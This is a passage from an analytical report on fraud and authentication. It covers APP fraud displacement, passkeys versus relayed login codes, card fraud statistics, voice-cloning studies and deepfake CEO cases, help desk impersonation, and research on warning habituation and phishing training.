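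The timing suggests that the rules were not the only cause. International losses, including those of businesses, rose by £24 million in 2024 and by another £20 million in 2025. The rules were in force for less than three months of 2024, and UK Finance counts cases when banks close them, so most of that year's rise came from payments made before the rules took effect. Banks were already preparing for the rules, which might have moved some fraud early. Crypto losses had been growing since the spring of 2023, before the regulator finalised the details of the rules.

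Even if the rules had caused the entire £39 million rise in consumers' international losses, that would cancel only a little over half of the £73 million saving. But stronger controls and handling claims cost firms an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year. If we count the international rise against the policy and add £18 million for savings on scams that victims had not yet reported, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. The displacement would also leave the victims it reached worse off, because someone tricked into paying a foreign account has no right to a refund under the rules.

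Some fraudsters kept to payments that the rules cover but changed the amounts. Several firms reported that after they tightened controls on large payments, fraudsters asked victims to make several smaller ones. The average claim rose from 1.7 payments to 2 in July 2025. The number of scam payments fell when the rules began but reached 44,600 in June 2025, above its 2023 peak, although much of the increase came from low-value purchase scams. Small payments are hard to catch because they look ordinary, and one firm described prevention in such cases as "almost non-existent". A bank that questioned every small payment would overwhelm its staff and annoy honest customers.

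Fraud may also move between banks. Delesalle and Davey (2026), in *Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor*, studied payments that customers start through another company's app or website instead of their bank's. In some cases, fraud through one such company rose at one bank for a while, then appeared to shift to another. They caution that the fraud may have moved after the first bank intervened, or that the apparent shift may reflect a delay in reporting.

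### When crime does not move

Research on other crimes is a reason not to assume that fraud always moves. In the review by Guerette and Bowers (2009) described earlier, displacement was no more common than its opposite, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. *The Effects of Hot Spots Policing on Crime* (Braga, Papachristos and Hureau, 2014), a review of projects in which police concentrate on a few high-crime places, similarly found that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer.

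One common explanation for diffusion is that offenders do not know exactly where the extra protection ends, so they avoid more places than they need to. This should apply less to payment fraud, because the reimbursement rules are public and a fraudster can try several kinds of payment in an afternoon and see which go through.

Diffusion can also happen because different crimes depend on the same resources. Fraudsters need an account to receive the money whether they break into a victim's online banking or persuade the victim to send it. Closing mule accounts should therefore reduce both frauds, even though the reimbursement rules cover only the second. Losses from break-ins to online, mobile and telephone banking fell by 27% in 2025, to £104.4 million, their lowest since 2014. Diffusion may not explain the whole fall, since fewer people now bank by phone or through a website, and the number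 of cases rose by 11%. Banks disagreed about the side effects of the rules. Some told the evaluators that their new controls had helped against other kinds of fraud, while others said that work on APP fraud had taken staff away from those other kinds.

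## Tricking people into handing over login codes

Banks often ask customers to confirm an online card payment with a one-time passcode, and fraudsters have responded by asking customers for their codes. Attackers had already done much the same with logins to email and company systems, where they and defenders have been adapting to each other for about thirty years.

### From passwords to passkeys

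A password proves only that the person typing it knows it. In the mid-1990s, fraudsters posing as staff of the internet provider AOL messaged its customers asking for their passwords. Later phishing relied mostly on fake login pages. A stolen password works until its owner changes it, so the thief can use it weeks later or sell it.

Login codes expire quickly, so an attacker can't save stolen ones to use later. Banks gave some customers code-generating tokens in the 2000s, and Google began offering codes by text message or app to all its users in 2011. A correct code proves that someone has just read it from the right phone or token, but not that the same person typed it into the website. Attackers can therefore trick a victim into entering a code on a fake page and pass it to the real site while it is still valid, which is called relaying. A fake Citibank page was doing this with passwords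 and codes as early as July 2006. Relaying can work against any code that a person reads in one place and types in another.

Approval prompts, which spread during the 2010s, don't require a code. The phone's owner taps yes or no to confirm whether they are trying to log in. A yes proves that someone holding the phone agreed to a login, but not that they started it. An attacker who has the password can keep triggering prompts until the owner taps yes by mistake or to stop the prompts. In September 2022 a contractor for Uber turned down several prompts before accepting one, and the attacker got into the company's internal systems.

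Number matching makes it harder to approve a login by accident. The login page shows a number, and the account owner has to type it into their phone. Microsoft made this compulsory for prompts in its Authenticator app in May 2023. An owner who isn't logging in has no number to type, so an attacker gains little by only sending repeated prompts. But an attacker can still give the owner the number, either by copying it from the real login page onto a fake one or by reading it out on a call while posing as IT support.

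Users don't have to pass anything on to log in with a passkey. The method first reached the public in 2014 in security keys, small devices that plug into a computer. Since 2022, Apple, Google and Microsoft have been building it into phones and computers under the name passkeys. Microsoft estimates that five billion passkeys are in use, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Pushes Users Toward Passkeys as Password Attacks Increase*.

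### Why a fake site cannot relay a passkey

When a customer creates a passkey for a bank's website, the customer's device generates a pair of linked keys. The bank keeps the public key. The private key stays on the device or in the customer's password manager, and the bank never sees it. Each login then has four steps:

1. The bank's site sends a new random number.
2. The browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to.
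3. The customer unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device uses the private key to sign the random number and the address together.
4. The bank uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the number is the one it sent and the address is its own.

Suppose the real site is bank.example and the victim has landed on bank-login.example. The browser offers only passkeys that belong to the address it is connected to, and the victim has none for the fake address, so the login stops there. Relaying a fresh random number from the real bank would not help the fraudsters either, because any answer from the victim's device would contain the fake address and the bank would reject it. Changing the address afterwards would invalidate the signature.

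The comparison of addresses involves no human judgement, so it works even if the fake page completely convinces the victim. A passcode works only if its owner never types it into the wrong site, which makes it partly a procedural safeguard. The app that generates the code cannot prevent this mistake, because it cannot detect which site the owner is looking at.

### What Google measured in 2018

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) compares the extra checks that Google applied to suspicious logins between February and May 2018. It covers about 350,000 hijacking attempts in three groups. In the automated group, programs tried leaked or guessed passwords on a huge number of accounts. In the bulk phishing group, criminals had stolen the passwords through phishing. The targeted group was small, with 453 checks on 214 accounts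 that attackers had singled out. The table shows the share of checks that the hijackers did not pass.

| Extra check | Automated | Bulk phishing | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% | 100% | – |
| Approval prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | – |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | – |
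| Giving the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Giving the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Giving the last login location | 100% | 10% | – |

A dash means fewer than ten cases. Some of the other cells also rest on small samples. The margin of error for security keys against phishing is 28 percentage points, so their perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, and the way they work is a better reason to trust them.

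Asking for the last login location stopped every automated attempt in the sample but only a tenth of the phishing attempts, since phishers can ask victims the same question on a phishing page. Security questions, such as a first pet's name, blocked 93% of phishing attempts, but largely because victims had forgotten the answers. When phishers answered one, they were wrong 78% of the time.

Phishers got past 4% of text-message codes but only 1% of prompts. Doerfler and colleagues think this is because a prompt shows the device type and location of whoever is logging in, so the owner may notice that something is wrong. A text message contained only the code. Codes sent by text could also stay valid for hours, compared with 30 to 60 seconds for codes from an app. Targeted attackers, who could spend more time on each victim, got past 24% of text-message codes and 10% of prompts.

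These block rates probably overstate how well the checks work, because they count every attacker who gave up or asked for a different check as blocked. Phishers skipped 38% of the text-message checks, for instance, and many of them might have passed if they had tried. Some of the automated programs may only have been testing whether a password worked.

Even so, text-message codes were still stopping most bulk phishing twelve years after the fake Citibank page. Relaying a code requires a fake site that works in real time, which few bulk phishers seem to have had in 2018. Since then, criminals have been able to rent one. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) attributes an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025 to one such rental service, Tycoon2FA. The bypass had been public since 2006, but it became a mass-market product only when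 someone packaged it for people who could not build it themselves. The 96% figure is therefore a poor guide to how well codes hold up now.

Microsoft led an operation against Tycoon2FA's infrastructure in March 2026, and by June the service's volume had fallen to 1.2 million messages a month, 92% below its earlier average. Tycoon2FA moved to new hosting but did not recover, and no single competitor has replaced it at that scale. The operation was a success against relaying, but Tycoon2FA's earlier average would have been less than 1% of the roughly 2.5 billion phishing emails Microsoft detected each month that spring.

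### How long a phishing campaign lasts

Browsers also protect people from phishing by warning them when they open a page on a list of known fakes. Users don't have to spot the fake themselves, but someone has to find the page and list it first. Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, measured how much time this delay gives attackers. Many fake pages load logos or other files from the company they imitate, so the company can see when people visit them. The researchers worked with a large financial services company and used these traces to track visits to more than 400,000 phishing addresses between October 2018 and September 2019.

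An average campaign lasted 21 hours from its first victim to its last. Security firms and others who look for phishing detected it about nine hours after the first victim visited. By then 63% of the victims had already visited, too early to see a browser warning. The warnings took about another seven hours to reach their full effect. The phishing pages were still 72% as effective as before one hour after detection, and 44% as effective after two hours. From the seventh hour, the figure stayed below 10%.

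Some campaigns last much longer than the average. The largest tenth of campaigns accounted for 89% of victims, and the biggest ran for 259 days on a single hacked website. Some fake pages stay up so long because they show harmless content to the automated programs that search for phishing. At least 7.4% of the visitors whom the company could identify as its customers later had a fraudulent transaction on their accounts, on average five days after the visit. Oest and colleagues could see only about 39% of the known phishing sites that imitated this company, and the results may differ for other brands.

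Recent campaigns can reach many people before anyone reacts. Microsoft reported that on 1 June 2026 one attacker emailed more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organisations in under three hours. Another campaign that month reached 107,000 people over two days, and SC Media described one from February that sent 1.2 million messages in three days. These figures do not show that campaigns have become shorter, because they measure how long the attackers spent sending, whereas the 21 hours runs from the first victim to the last, and because Microsoft chose campaigns that were notable. The emails of 1 June contained no link and invited a reply instead, so browsers had no page to warn about.

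Fraudsters have more than enough time to relay login codes in the hours before detection, because they need each victim for only a minute or so and log in while the victim is still on the page.

### Going around the login

Attackers may not need someone's private key, even if it is hard to steal. Expert Insights' *97% Of Identity Attacks Involve Passwords, Says Microsoft* quotes Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys. He says the only way to get the key is to take the person's device, which an attacker cannot do to thousands of people at once.

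After a successful login, the website gives the browser a token that keeps the user logged in. Anyone who copies the token can usually use the account until the token expires, however strong the login was. An attacker who relays a victim's passcode to the website also gets a token. Malicious software on the victim's computer can steal one even after a login with a passkey.

Microsoft (2025) published a breakdown of the attacks on user accounts that it detected between April and June 2025:

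| Type of attack | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| Guessing passwords | More than 97% |
| Stealing tokens with malicious software | 2.4% |
| Relaying a login through a fake site | 0.24% |
| Attacking the extra check itself | 0.003% |
| Getting the user to authorise a malicious app | 0.0005% |

Token theft was ten times as common as relaying. However, the table counts attacks rather than losses, and a program that guesses passwords may try thousands of accounts for each one it opens. The table also suggests that most attackers have not adapted at all. Many accounts still have only a password, so attackers can keep using an old, easy method. Allodi and colleagues found attackers doing the same with software exploits.

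Microsoft claims that multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, reduces the risk of a break-in by more than 99%. That is a very good reason to add a second check to an account that has none. But it is little evidence about whether a texted code would stop someone who can relay it, because a safeguard that stopped all password guessing and nothing else would still stop over 97% of the attacks in the table.

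Many accounts offer a weaker login method for people who cannot use the strong one. In one experiment, 38% of users did not have their phone with them when a login check required it, according to Google (2019). If a site accepts a passkey but also a password with a texted code, attackers can use a fake page to collect the password and code. Google's system in 2018 chose the strongest check the account's owner should be able to pass, and did not let anyone who failed it switch to a weaker type. This stops attackers from falling back on an easier check, but it also locks out some genuine owners until they find their phone. Attackers can also phone a company's help desk and ask it to reset the login.

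Device authorisation is harder to defend because the victim is on the real site. It lets people sign in on televisions and other equipment without a convenient keyboard. The device shows a short code, which its owner enters on a website, on a phone or computer, to connect the device to an account. In device code phishing, the attacker requests the code and persuades the victim to enter it and approve the connection. The passkey's address check passes, and the victim's login connects the attacker's device to the victim's account. Employers can block these requests for staff who never need them, so those staff don't have to judge whether a request is genuine.

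In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft saw early signs that criminals were selling device code phishing as a service, though it was not yet on the scale of other phishing. Relaying started to become common at this stage, and device code phishing may do the same. Relaying took more than a decade to get there, but device code phishing may take much less time because the criminal market for phishing services already exists.

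Voice phishing is the fastest-growing threat in Microsoft's quarterly figures. By the end of June 2026, weekly malicious calls over Teams, its workplace chat and calling app, were nearly ten times their mid-2025 level. The calls had grown by only about 80% since the start of the year, so they had already increased more than fivefold before the March operation against Tycoon2FA. That is too early for the rise to be explained by attackers switching from Tycoon2FA.

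Passkeys are still a good choice. Microsoft (2026) ranks them and other phishing-resistant login methods among the best safeguards available, and reports that 99.6% of its internal users and devices now use such methods. Passkeys completely removed one bypass for the logins that require them. The remaining routes need separate protection, such as tokens that expire sooner or work only on the device that received them.

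### Twice as many card frauds, at less than half the size

UK card payments are a test of what happens to passcodes when fraudsters know how to get them and banks keep using them anyway. UK Finance says that criminals use the codes they trick out of cardholders to approve a purchase or to add the card to a digital wallet on a phone. It also says that passcodes and related checks have reduced the average loss per case. These are its figures for remote purchase fraud, with the averages worked out from the totals:

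| Year | Cases | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.44m | £432.3m | £300 |
| 2018 | 2.05m | £506.4m | £247 |
| 2021 | 2.43m | £412.5m | £170 |
| 2023 | 2.13m | £360.5m | £169 |
| 2025 | 3.20m | £423.5m | £132 |

The rise in cases and the fall in the average loss almost cancelled out, leaving total losses 2% lower in 2025 than in 2016.

Passcodes probably don't explain the whole fall in the average. UK rules requiring stronger checks on online card payments took full effect only in March 2022, and more than three quarters of the fall had happened by 2021. Some banks were already using codes by then, which could explain part of that early fall. But people were also buying more everyday things online, and fraudsters may have chosen smaller purchases because these attract less attention. The rules also let banks skip the extra check for some small or low-risk payments, which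 gives fraudsters another reason to keep amounts small.

Between 2021 and 2023, as the rules came fully into force, cases fell by 12% and the average loss per case hardly changed. If the codes caused this fall, they did so by stopping some frauds altogether. Over the next two years, cases rose by 50% and losses by 17%. This is roughly what we would expect if a bypass had spread, and it fits what UK Finance says about deception, but the figures do not show how many of the new cases involved a code.

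Whether this counts as graceful degradation depends partly on how the fraudster uses the code. If the code approves a single purchase, the fraudster has to deceive the cardholder again to make another, which limits the harm from each deception. If it adds the card to the fraudster's digital wallet, the fraudster can make many purchases before the bank or the cardholder notices. UK Finance does not say what share of cases involves each use.

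The saving also depends on how many frauds there would have been without passcodes. If all 3.2 million cases in 2025 would have happened anyway, at the 2016 average of £300 each, losses would have been about £960 million, and the smaller average saved more than £530 million that year. But fraudsters may be attacking more cards because each one brings in less. In that case, the safeguard caused some of the extra cases, and the true saving is much smaller. There is no group of similar cases without passcodes to settle the question.

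Banks' figures for all card fraud suggest that card security as a whole has not collapsed. Fraud on UK cards fell from 8.4p per £100 spent in 2016 to 5.7p in 2025. By the banks' estimates, they stopped 69% of attempted card fraud by value in 2025, up from 61%. Passcodes are only one of the controls behind these numbers.

For the banks, which refund almost all victims of remote purchase fraud, this looks like fairly graceful degradation, since the bypass has spread without pushing losses above their 2016 level. Cardholders have done worse, because more than twice as many cards now need cancelling and replacing, and their owners have to report the fraud and wait for the refund. Between 2016 and 2025, total losses fell by £8.8 million and cases rose by 1.76 million, so losses fell by £5 for each extra case. If the time and trouble a cardholder spends dealing with a fraud is worth more than £5,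 remote purchase fraud did more harm in 2025 than in 2016.

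## Cloned voices, callback rules and help desks

An accounts clerk who has worked with the same finance director for years has probably never asked the director for proof of identity over the phone, because recognising the voice was enough. No policy required this check, but it worked as long as few people could imitate a particular voice well. Voice cloning software can now do this from a short recording.

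### How often people accept a cloned voice

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people in the US, using two recorded answers from each and a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. They then played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. The two clips had different words, and nobody told the listeners that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, the median listener accepted them as one person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of the same person and 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not accepting every pair.

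Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

None of these listeners knew the speakers, so the clerk might do better with a clone of the director. In *Intonation Perception in Real and Synthetic Speech across Varying Familiarity Levels*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 17 Mandarin speakers, who heard two people they knew and two strangers. The listeners matched a clone to the real speaker about 85% of the time, and knowing the speaker made no significant difference. But a study this small could easily miss a real advantage, and the researchers had selected the best clones. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave an animated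 character the cloned voice of an online personality whom their 65 participants followed. Those who mentioned recognising the voice often added that it differed from the original. However, they knew that the character was artificial and were under no pressure to make a payment.

Telling people to listen more carefully has a cost as well. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, repeated a 2021 online game in which players judge whether a clip is real or fake. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on real voices fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. The stable figure for fakes is partly a result of including older, easier systems. Players caught only 61% of the fakes made with commercial services, which are the ones a fraudster can most easily buy. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells such a service.)

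Suppose a company received 1,000 calls, one of them in a cloned voice, and its staff did as well as these players. They would have a 61% chance of catching the clone, and would wrongly suspect about 359 genuine callers. Half the clips in the game are fake, so staff would probably raise fewer false alarms than the players, but they would also miss more clones.

Hearing a scam script does not seem to help people recognise an AI voice either. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of scam calls, half read by humans and half by generic AI voices. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. Only two people read the human clips, and their scripted "ums" may have made them sound artificial.

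### Why a callback survives a perfect imitation

A callback rule for changes to a supplier's bank details has five steps:

1. A request arrives by email, by phone or on a video call.
2. The clerk ends any call in progress and ignores any phone number in the request.
3. The clerk looks up the number that the company already had on file.
4. The clerk dials that number, asks whether the supplier made the request and has the supplier read out the new account details.
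5. The company changes the details only if the answers agree with the request.

A cloned voice makes the request in step 1 more convincing, but it doesn't change who answers in step 4. The rule tests whether someone who controls a known phone number confirms the request, and it works even if the clerk has never heard the supplier's voice. The clerk has to place the call because fraudsters can fake the number shown on an incoming call.

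The rule fails if the number on file is wrong, as in the invented case of the cleaning contractor. A company that confirms each new phone number by calling the old one needs another way to check suppliers who really have lost their old number.

Fraudsters can also intercept a correctly dialled callback through a SIM swap, in which they persuade a mobile phone company to move a customer's number to their own phone. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 971 SIM swap complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, down from 1,075 in 2023. Losses in 2025 were $17.4 million. These figures may leave out SIM swaps used in a larger fraud, because the FBI files each complaint under only one type of crime. A company can reduce the risk by keeping a landline number or a second contact on file, but a callback to a mobile still depends on the phone company's own checks.

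Sometimes the call reaches the right office, but the person who answers is mistaken or dishonest. A bookkeeper at the supplier may confirm the change because of an email from a colleague's hijacked account, or may be working with the fraudsters. Asking a second person at the supplier helps against a dishonest bookkeeper, but not if both people rely on the same email.

The fourth weakness is an exception for urgent payments. If the finance director can waive the callback by phone, a fraudster no longer needs the supplier's number and only has to sound like the director, because the clerk is again relying on recognising a voice. A company can keep an emergency route without this weakness by requiring the clerk to call the director back on a number already on file.

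Banks sometimes catch a fraudulent payment after the payer's own checks have failed. In March 2025, the FBI had banks freeze an account after a home buyer in Missouri received false payment instructions that appeared to come from a title company. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money. This check relied on the account's history, so it would have worked however convincing the request was, but it needed an earlier victim to report the account. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team acted on 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and got 58% of the money frozen.

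### The Arup video call

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. It said the company had to carry out a secret transaction, according to the South China Morning Post. The employee was suspicious at first (Fortune, 2024), but put his doubts aside after a video call with people who looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues, and later sent the money. Police said every other participant was an imitation made from publicly available video and audio (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024).

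Over about a week he made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts. He discovered the fraud when he contacted headquarters, according to Business Insider. Police received a report on 29 January, and Arup confirmed in May that it was the victim.

The fraudsters had arranged the video call, though it may have felt like a way to check the message. Calling the chief financial officer on a number from the company directory would probably have exposed the fraud before the first transfer, as contacting headquarters did after the last. The payments averaged HK$13 million, and a callback before any of them could still have saved that payment and the ones after it.

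According to Tech Monitor, senior police officer Baron Chan told reporters he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and added AI voices. If so, the fake colleagues might have been unable to answer an unexpected question.

### The call to Ferrari

In July 2024, news outlets reported that a caller had posed as Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and tried to get an executive at the company to help with a secret deal. The caller imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*. He said he was using a different mobile number because the matter was confidential. He also said the deal might run into problems related to China and required a currency-hedging transaction, according to ITPro Today's *Ferrari Narrowly Dodges Deepfake Scam Simulating Deal-Hungry CEO*.

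The executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the voice. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier. The caller hung up. Fortune (2024) attributes this account to unnamed people familiar with the call and reports that Ferrari declined to comment.

The question worked, but the executive asked it only after the voice had made him suspicious, and a better clone might have given him no reason to ask. He also knew Vigna well enough to have a suitable question ready. A junior employee in another country might not, and many people would hesitate to ask their chief executive for proof of identity. If a rule requires a callback for every such request, employees don't have to notice something wrong or find the courage to challenge their boss. The executive would have dialled Vigna's usual number, so the unfamiliar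 mobile number would not have mattered.

### Code words and personal questions

Code words and personal questions help when a callback is impossible, for example when a relative calls from a stranger's phone after an accident. Both test what the caller knows, so cloning a voice is not enough to pass them.

A family has to choose its code word in advance, and can pick one with no connection to the family so that a fraudster cannot find it on their social media. But because the word is the same every time, a fraudster who tricks one relative into saying it can use it on all the others until the family finds out and changes it. The person in trouble should therefore be the one to say the word, and relatives should never say it to a caller who has not already given it.

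A personal question needs no preparation, and a fraudster cannot know in advance what it will be, but other people may know the answer. A pet's name is often on social media, and an intruder who has read someone's email may know about recent conversations. If Vigna had recommended the book by email, access to his mailbox might have been enough to find the answer. The safest questions are about something recent that two people discussed only in person, provided the real person remembers it. Genuine users often forget the answers to security questions, as Google's figures showed.

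Neither method suits an accounts department that deals with hundreds of suppliers. A code word that many employees know will not stay secret for long, and a clerk may have no shared memories with a supplier's bookkeeper. A callback is usually better for a company.

### Why help desks can undo a strong login

Passkeys stop fake websites from relaying a login, but employees still lose their phones and forget their passwords, and someone has to restore their access. This is often a help desk, whose staff must identify a caller who may have lost what normally proves their identity. If a company gives everyone passkeys but resets access for anyone who knows an employee number, an attacker who learns that number can still get into the employee's account.

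The cleaning products company Clorox says hackers got into its network this way in August 2023. It is suing Cognizant, the technology firm that ran its help desk from 2013 to 2023. Cognizant's staff were supposed to verify callers with Clorox's own identity system and notify the relevant people after any reset, according to *Clorox Sues Cognizant After Hack Exposes Lapses in Identity Verification* in Today's General Counsel. Clorox alleges that a hacker called twice, posing as the same employee each time, and that staff reset passwords and the extra login check without verifying the caller's identity. In its complaint, Clorox says Cognizant "was not duped by any elaborate ploy", quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cognizant Agents Gave Hackers Passwords, Clorox Says in Lawsuit* (2025).

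Clorox puts the damage at $380 million, including more than $49 million to repair the effects of the attack (Business Today, 2025). Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help desk services, which it "reasonably performed" (Carrier Management, 2025). In March 2026 a California judge dismissed Clorox's claim of intentional misrepresentation but let most of the lawsuit continue, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). The ruling did not settle whether the allegations are true.

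If they are, the hacker did not need to get around the procedure, because the staff never carried it out. Software could have prevented that failure by refusing to reset a password until the identity system had approved the caller. The approval step would then be a technical safeguard, but the evidence used to approve the caller would not be. The complaint's partial transcripts reportedly show staff failing to ask even for an employee number or a manager's name, and a well-prepared hacker might have known both.

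The attack on the British retailer Marks and Spencer in April 2025 seems to have involved better preparation. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers got in on 17 April through "sophisticated impersonation" (*UK economic security*, 2025). He said they "appeared as an individual, with their details" rather than simply asking someone to change a password, and that a third party was also involved. Claims Journal (2025) reported that the attackers impersonated one of the retailer's third-party users. Norman's account of the entry does not mention a help desk, so the case is better evidence about impersonation than about help desks. The account also comes from the hacked company, which has a reason to describe its attackers as sophisticated.

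About 50,000 people, including contractors, worked on Marks and Spencer's systems. Norman said an attacker needed to be lucky with only one of them. The company noticed the intruders on 19 April, two days after they got in, and shut down some systems to protect them. It estimated that the attack would reduce its profit by £300 million before insurance payments and other savings.

A clerk who changes a supplier's bank details for an impostor exposes the payments to that supplier, but a help desk that resets an account for one can do far more damage, because the reset can let the attacker into the whole network. The company can limit the harm by having the desk call employees back on a number already on file or ask their manager to confirm the request, and by restricting what an account can do for a day or so after a reset. All of these measures delay employees with genuine problems, whom the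 help desk is supposed to get back to work quickly.

### What the FBI's figures say about AI

Business email compromise, in which fraudsters divert money transfers, cost victims $3.05 billion in 2025. Complaints and losses have changed less than one might expect since voice cloning became cheap:

| Year | Complaints | Losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95bn | $137,000 |
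| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77bn | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05bn | $123,000 |

Losses from this fraud were 3% higher in 2025 than in 2023, while losses from all the crimes reported to the center rose by about two thirds, from $12.5 billion to $20.9 billion. Cloned voices have not caused a sudden collapse in companies' defences. They may still have made some attacks more successful, if better controls at other companies offset the effect on total losses.

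The FBI tagged 135 of the 2025 business email compromise complaints, with losses of $30.3 million, as related to AI. Their average loss was about $224,000, nearly twice the average for all business email compromise. Fraudsters may use AI more often when they are after a large payment, or companies that lose more may investigate more thoroughly and find the AI. Across all crimes, the FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4% of all reported losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, and distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, for just over $5 million.

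There are no comparable AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so the tag cannot yet show a trend. The FBI applies it when a complaint refers to AI, but victims often cannot tell that AI was used, and the more convincing an imitation is, the less likely it is to be counted.

SecureWorld's *FBI* calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The figure is very probably too low, but it is not strictly a minimum, because a complaint can mention AI when the fraudster used none, for example if the victim lost money on a fake AI company. The 1% figure for business email compromise is best read as the share of losses in which victims noticed or suspected AI. The share in which fraudsters used it could be many times higher.

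## How warnings, training and approval prompts wear off

Callback rules and help desk checks depend on staff following the same steps properly every time, even though almost every caller is genuine. Procedures like these can weaken even when no attacker is trying to defeat them. People respond less to something they have seen many times, which psychologists call habituation. They also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. And most employees will put only limited effort into security when it isn't their main job.

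### Security warnings

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues tracked habituation over a five-day working week. Fifteen people spent about half an hour a day in a brain scanner while a camera followed their eyes. Each day they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software, and rated how serious the warnings were.

Participants' eyes stopped at an average of 9.1 points on each warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, the number fell by about a quarter of a stop with each repeat, so the fourth showing got about 0.76 fewer stops than the first. After a night without warnings, it rose by about 0.37, roughly half of the day's decline. Activity in the brain areas that process images also fell as the warnings repeated. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, another scanning study by Anderson,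 Kirwan and colleagues, found a dramatic drop after only the second exposure.

Someone who recognises a warning may not need to read it again, so looking at it less is not always a mistake. Vance and colleagues tested whether behaviour changed as well by following people installing apps on mobile devices for three weeks. By the end, participants heeded permission warnings much less often, even though they saw fewer than five a day on average.

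Changing a warning's appearance, for example by adding a symbol, a red background or movement, slowed the decline in both experiments but did not stop it. The changes led people to heed warnings 20% more of the time, according to BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018).

People can also stop noticing what a familiar message says. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues in which people saw the same message repeatedly in quick succession before its content changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately.

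### Rare targets and limited effort

Psychologists have studied the low-prevalence effect mainly in visual search, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Someone who has checked hundreds of bags without finding a weapon tends to stop looking sooner and to need more evidence before calling something a weapon. Redesigning the screen does not fix this, because the screener has correctly learned that bags almost never contain weapons. An accounts clerk who has made 300 callbacks and heard 300 genuine confirmations is in much the same position.

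Beautement, Sasse and Wonham called the limit on effort a "compliance budget". In their account, employees weigh the trouble a security task causes against its benefits, and their willingness to comply runs out as the demands add up. Adding a check of little value may therefore weaken a valuable one. If the clerk also has to change a password every month and pass a weekly security quiz, skipping a callback becomes more tempting.

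### Two trials of phishing training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who falls for one. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, tested this on 14,733 employees of a large company, each of whom received eight fake emails over 15 months. A randomly chosen half were shown the training page if they fell for an email. That half took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, while the other half took 2,155. The training page appears to have made employees more likely to fall for phishing.

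A false sense of security is one possible reason. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43% of those who remembered the training page said it made them feel safe. But only 151 people completed the questionnaire, and the trial tested only voluntary training, which employees could close without reading.

In the same trial, warnings reduced dangerous actions by about two thirds. The third of employees who saw no warning on the fake emails took 2,994 dangerous actions, compared with 998 for the third who saw a short warning and 893 for the third who saw a detailed one. This is consistent with the research on habituation, because the company put these warnings only on its own fake emails. Nobody saw more than eight of them in 15 months, and every one was correct. A real filter would also mark some genuine emails, and staff would see its warnings more often.

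*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed a similar trial at UC San Diego Health in 2023. The trial sent fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees over eight months and compared four kinds of training with a control group that got none. The trained employees' average failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's.

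The subject of the email mattered far more than training. A message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. An attacker who switched from the first to the second would fool another 29% of recipients, about 17 times the reduction from training. The share of employees who had been fooled at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth.

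Employees closed between 37% and 51% of the training pages immediately, depending on the type of training, and completed only 24% of sessions overall. They completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones, so engagement was low from the start and did not fall with repetition. This pattern fits the compliance budget better than habituation.

### The case for training, and for reporting

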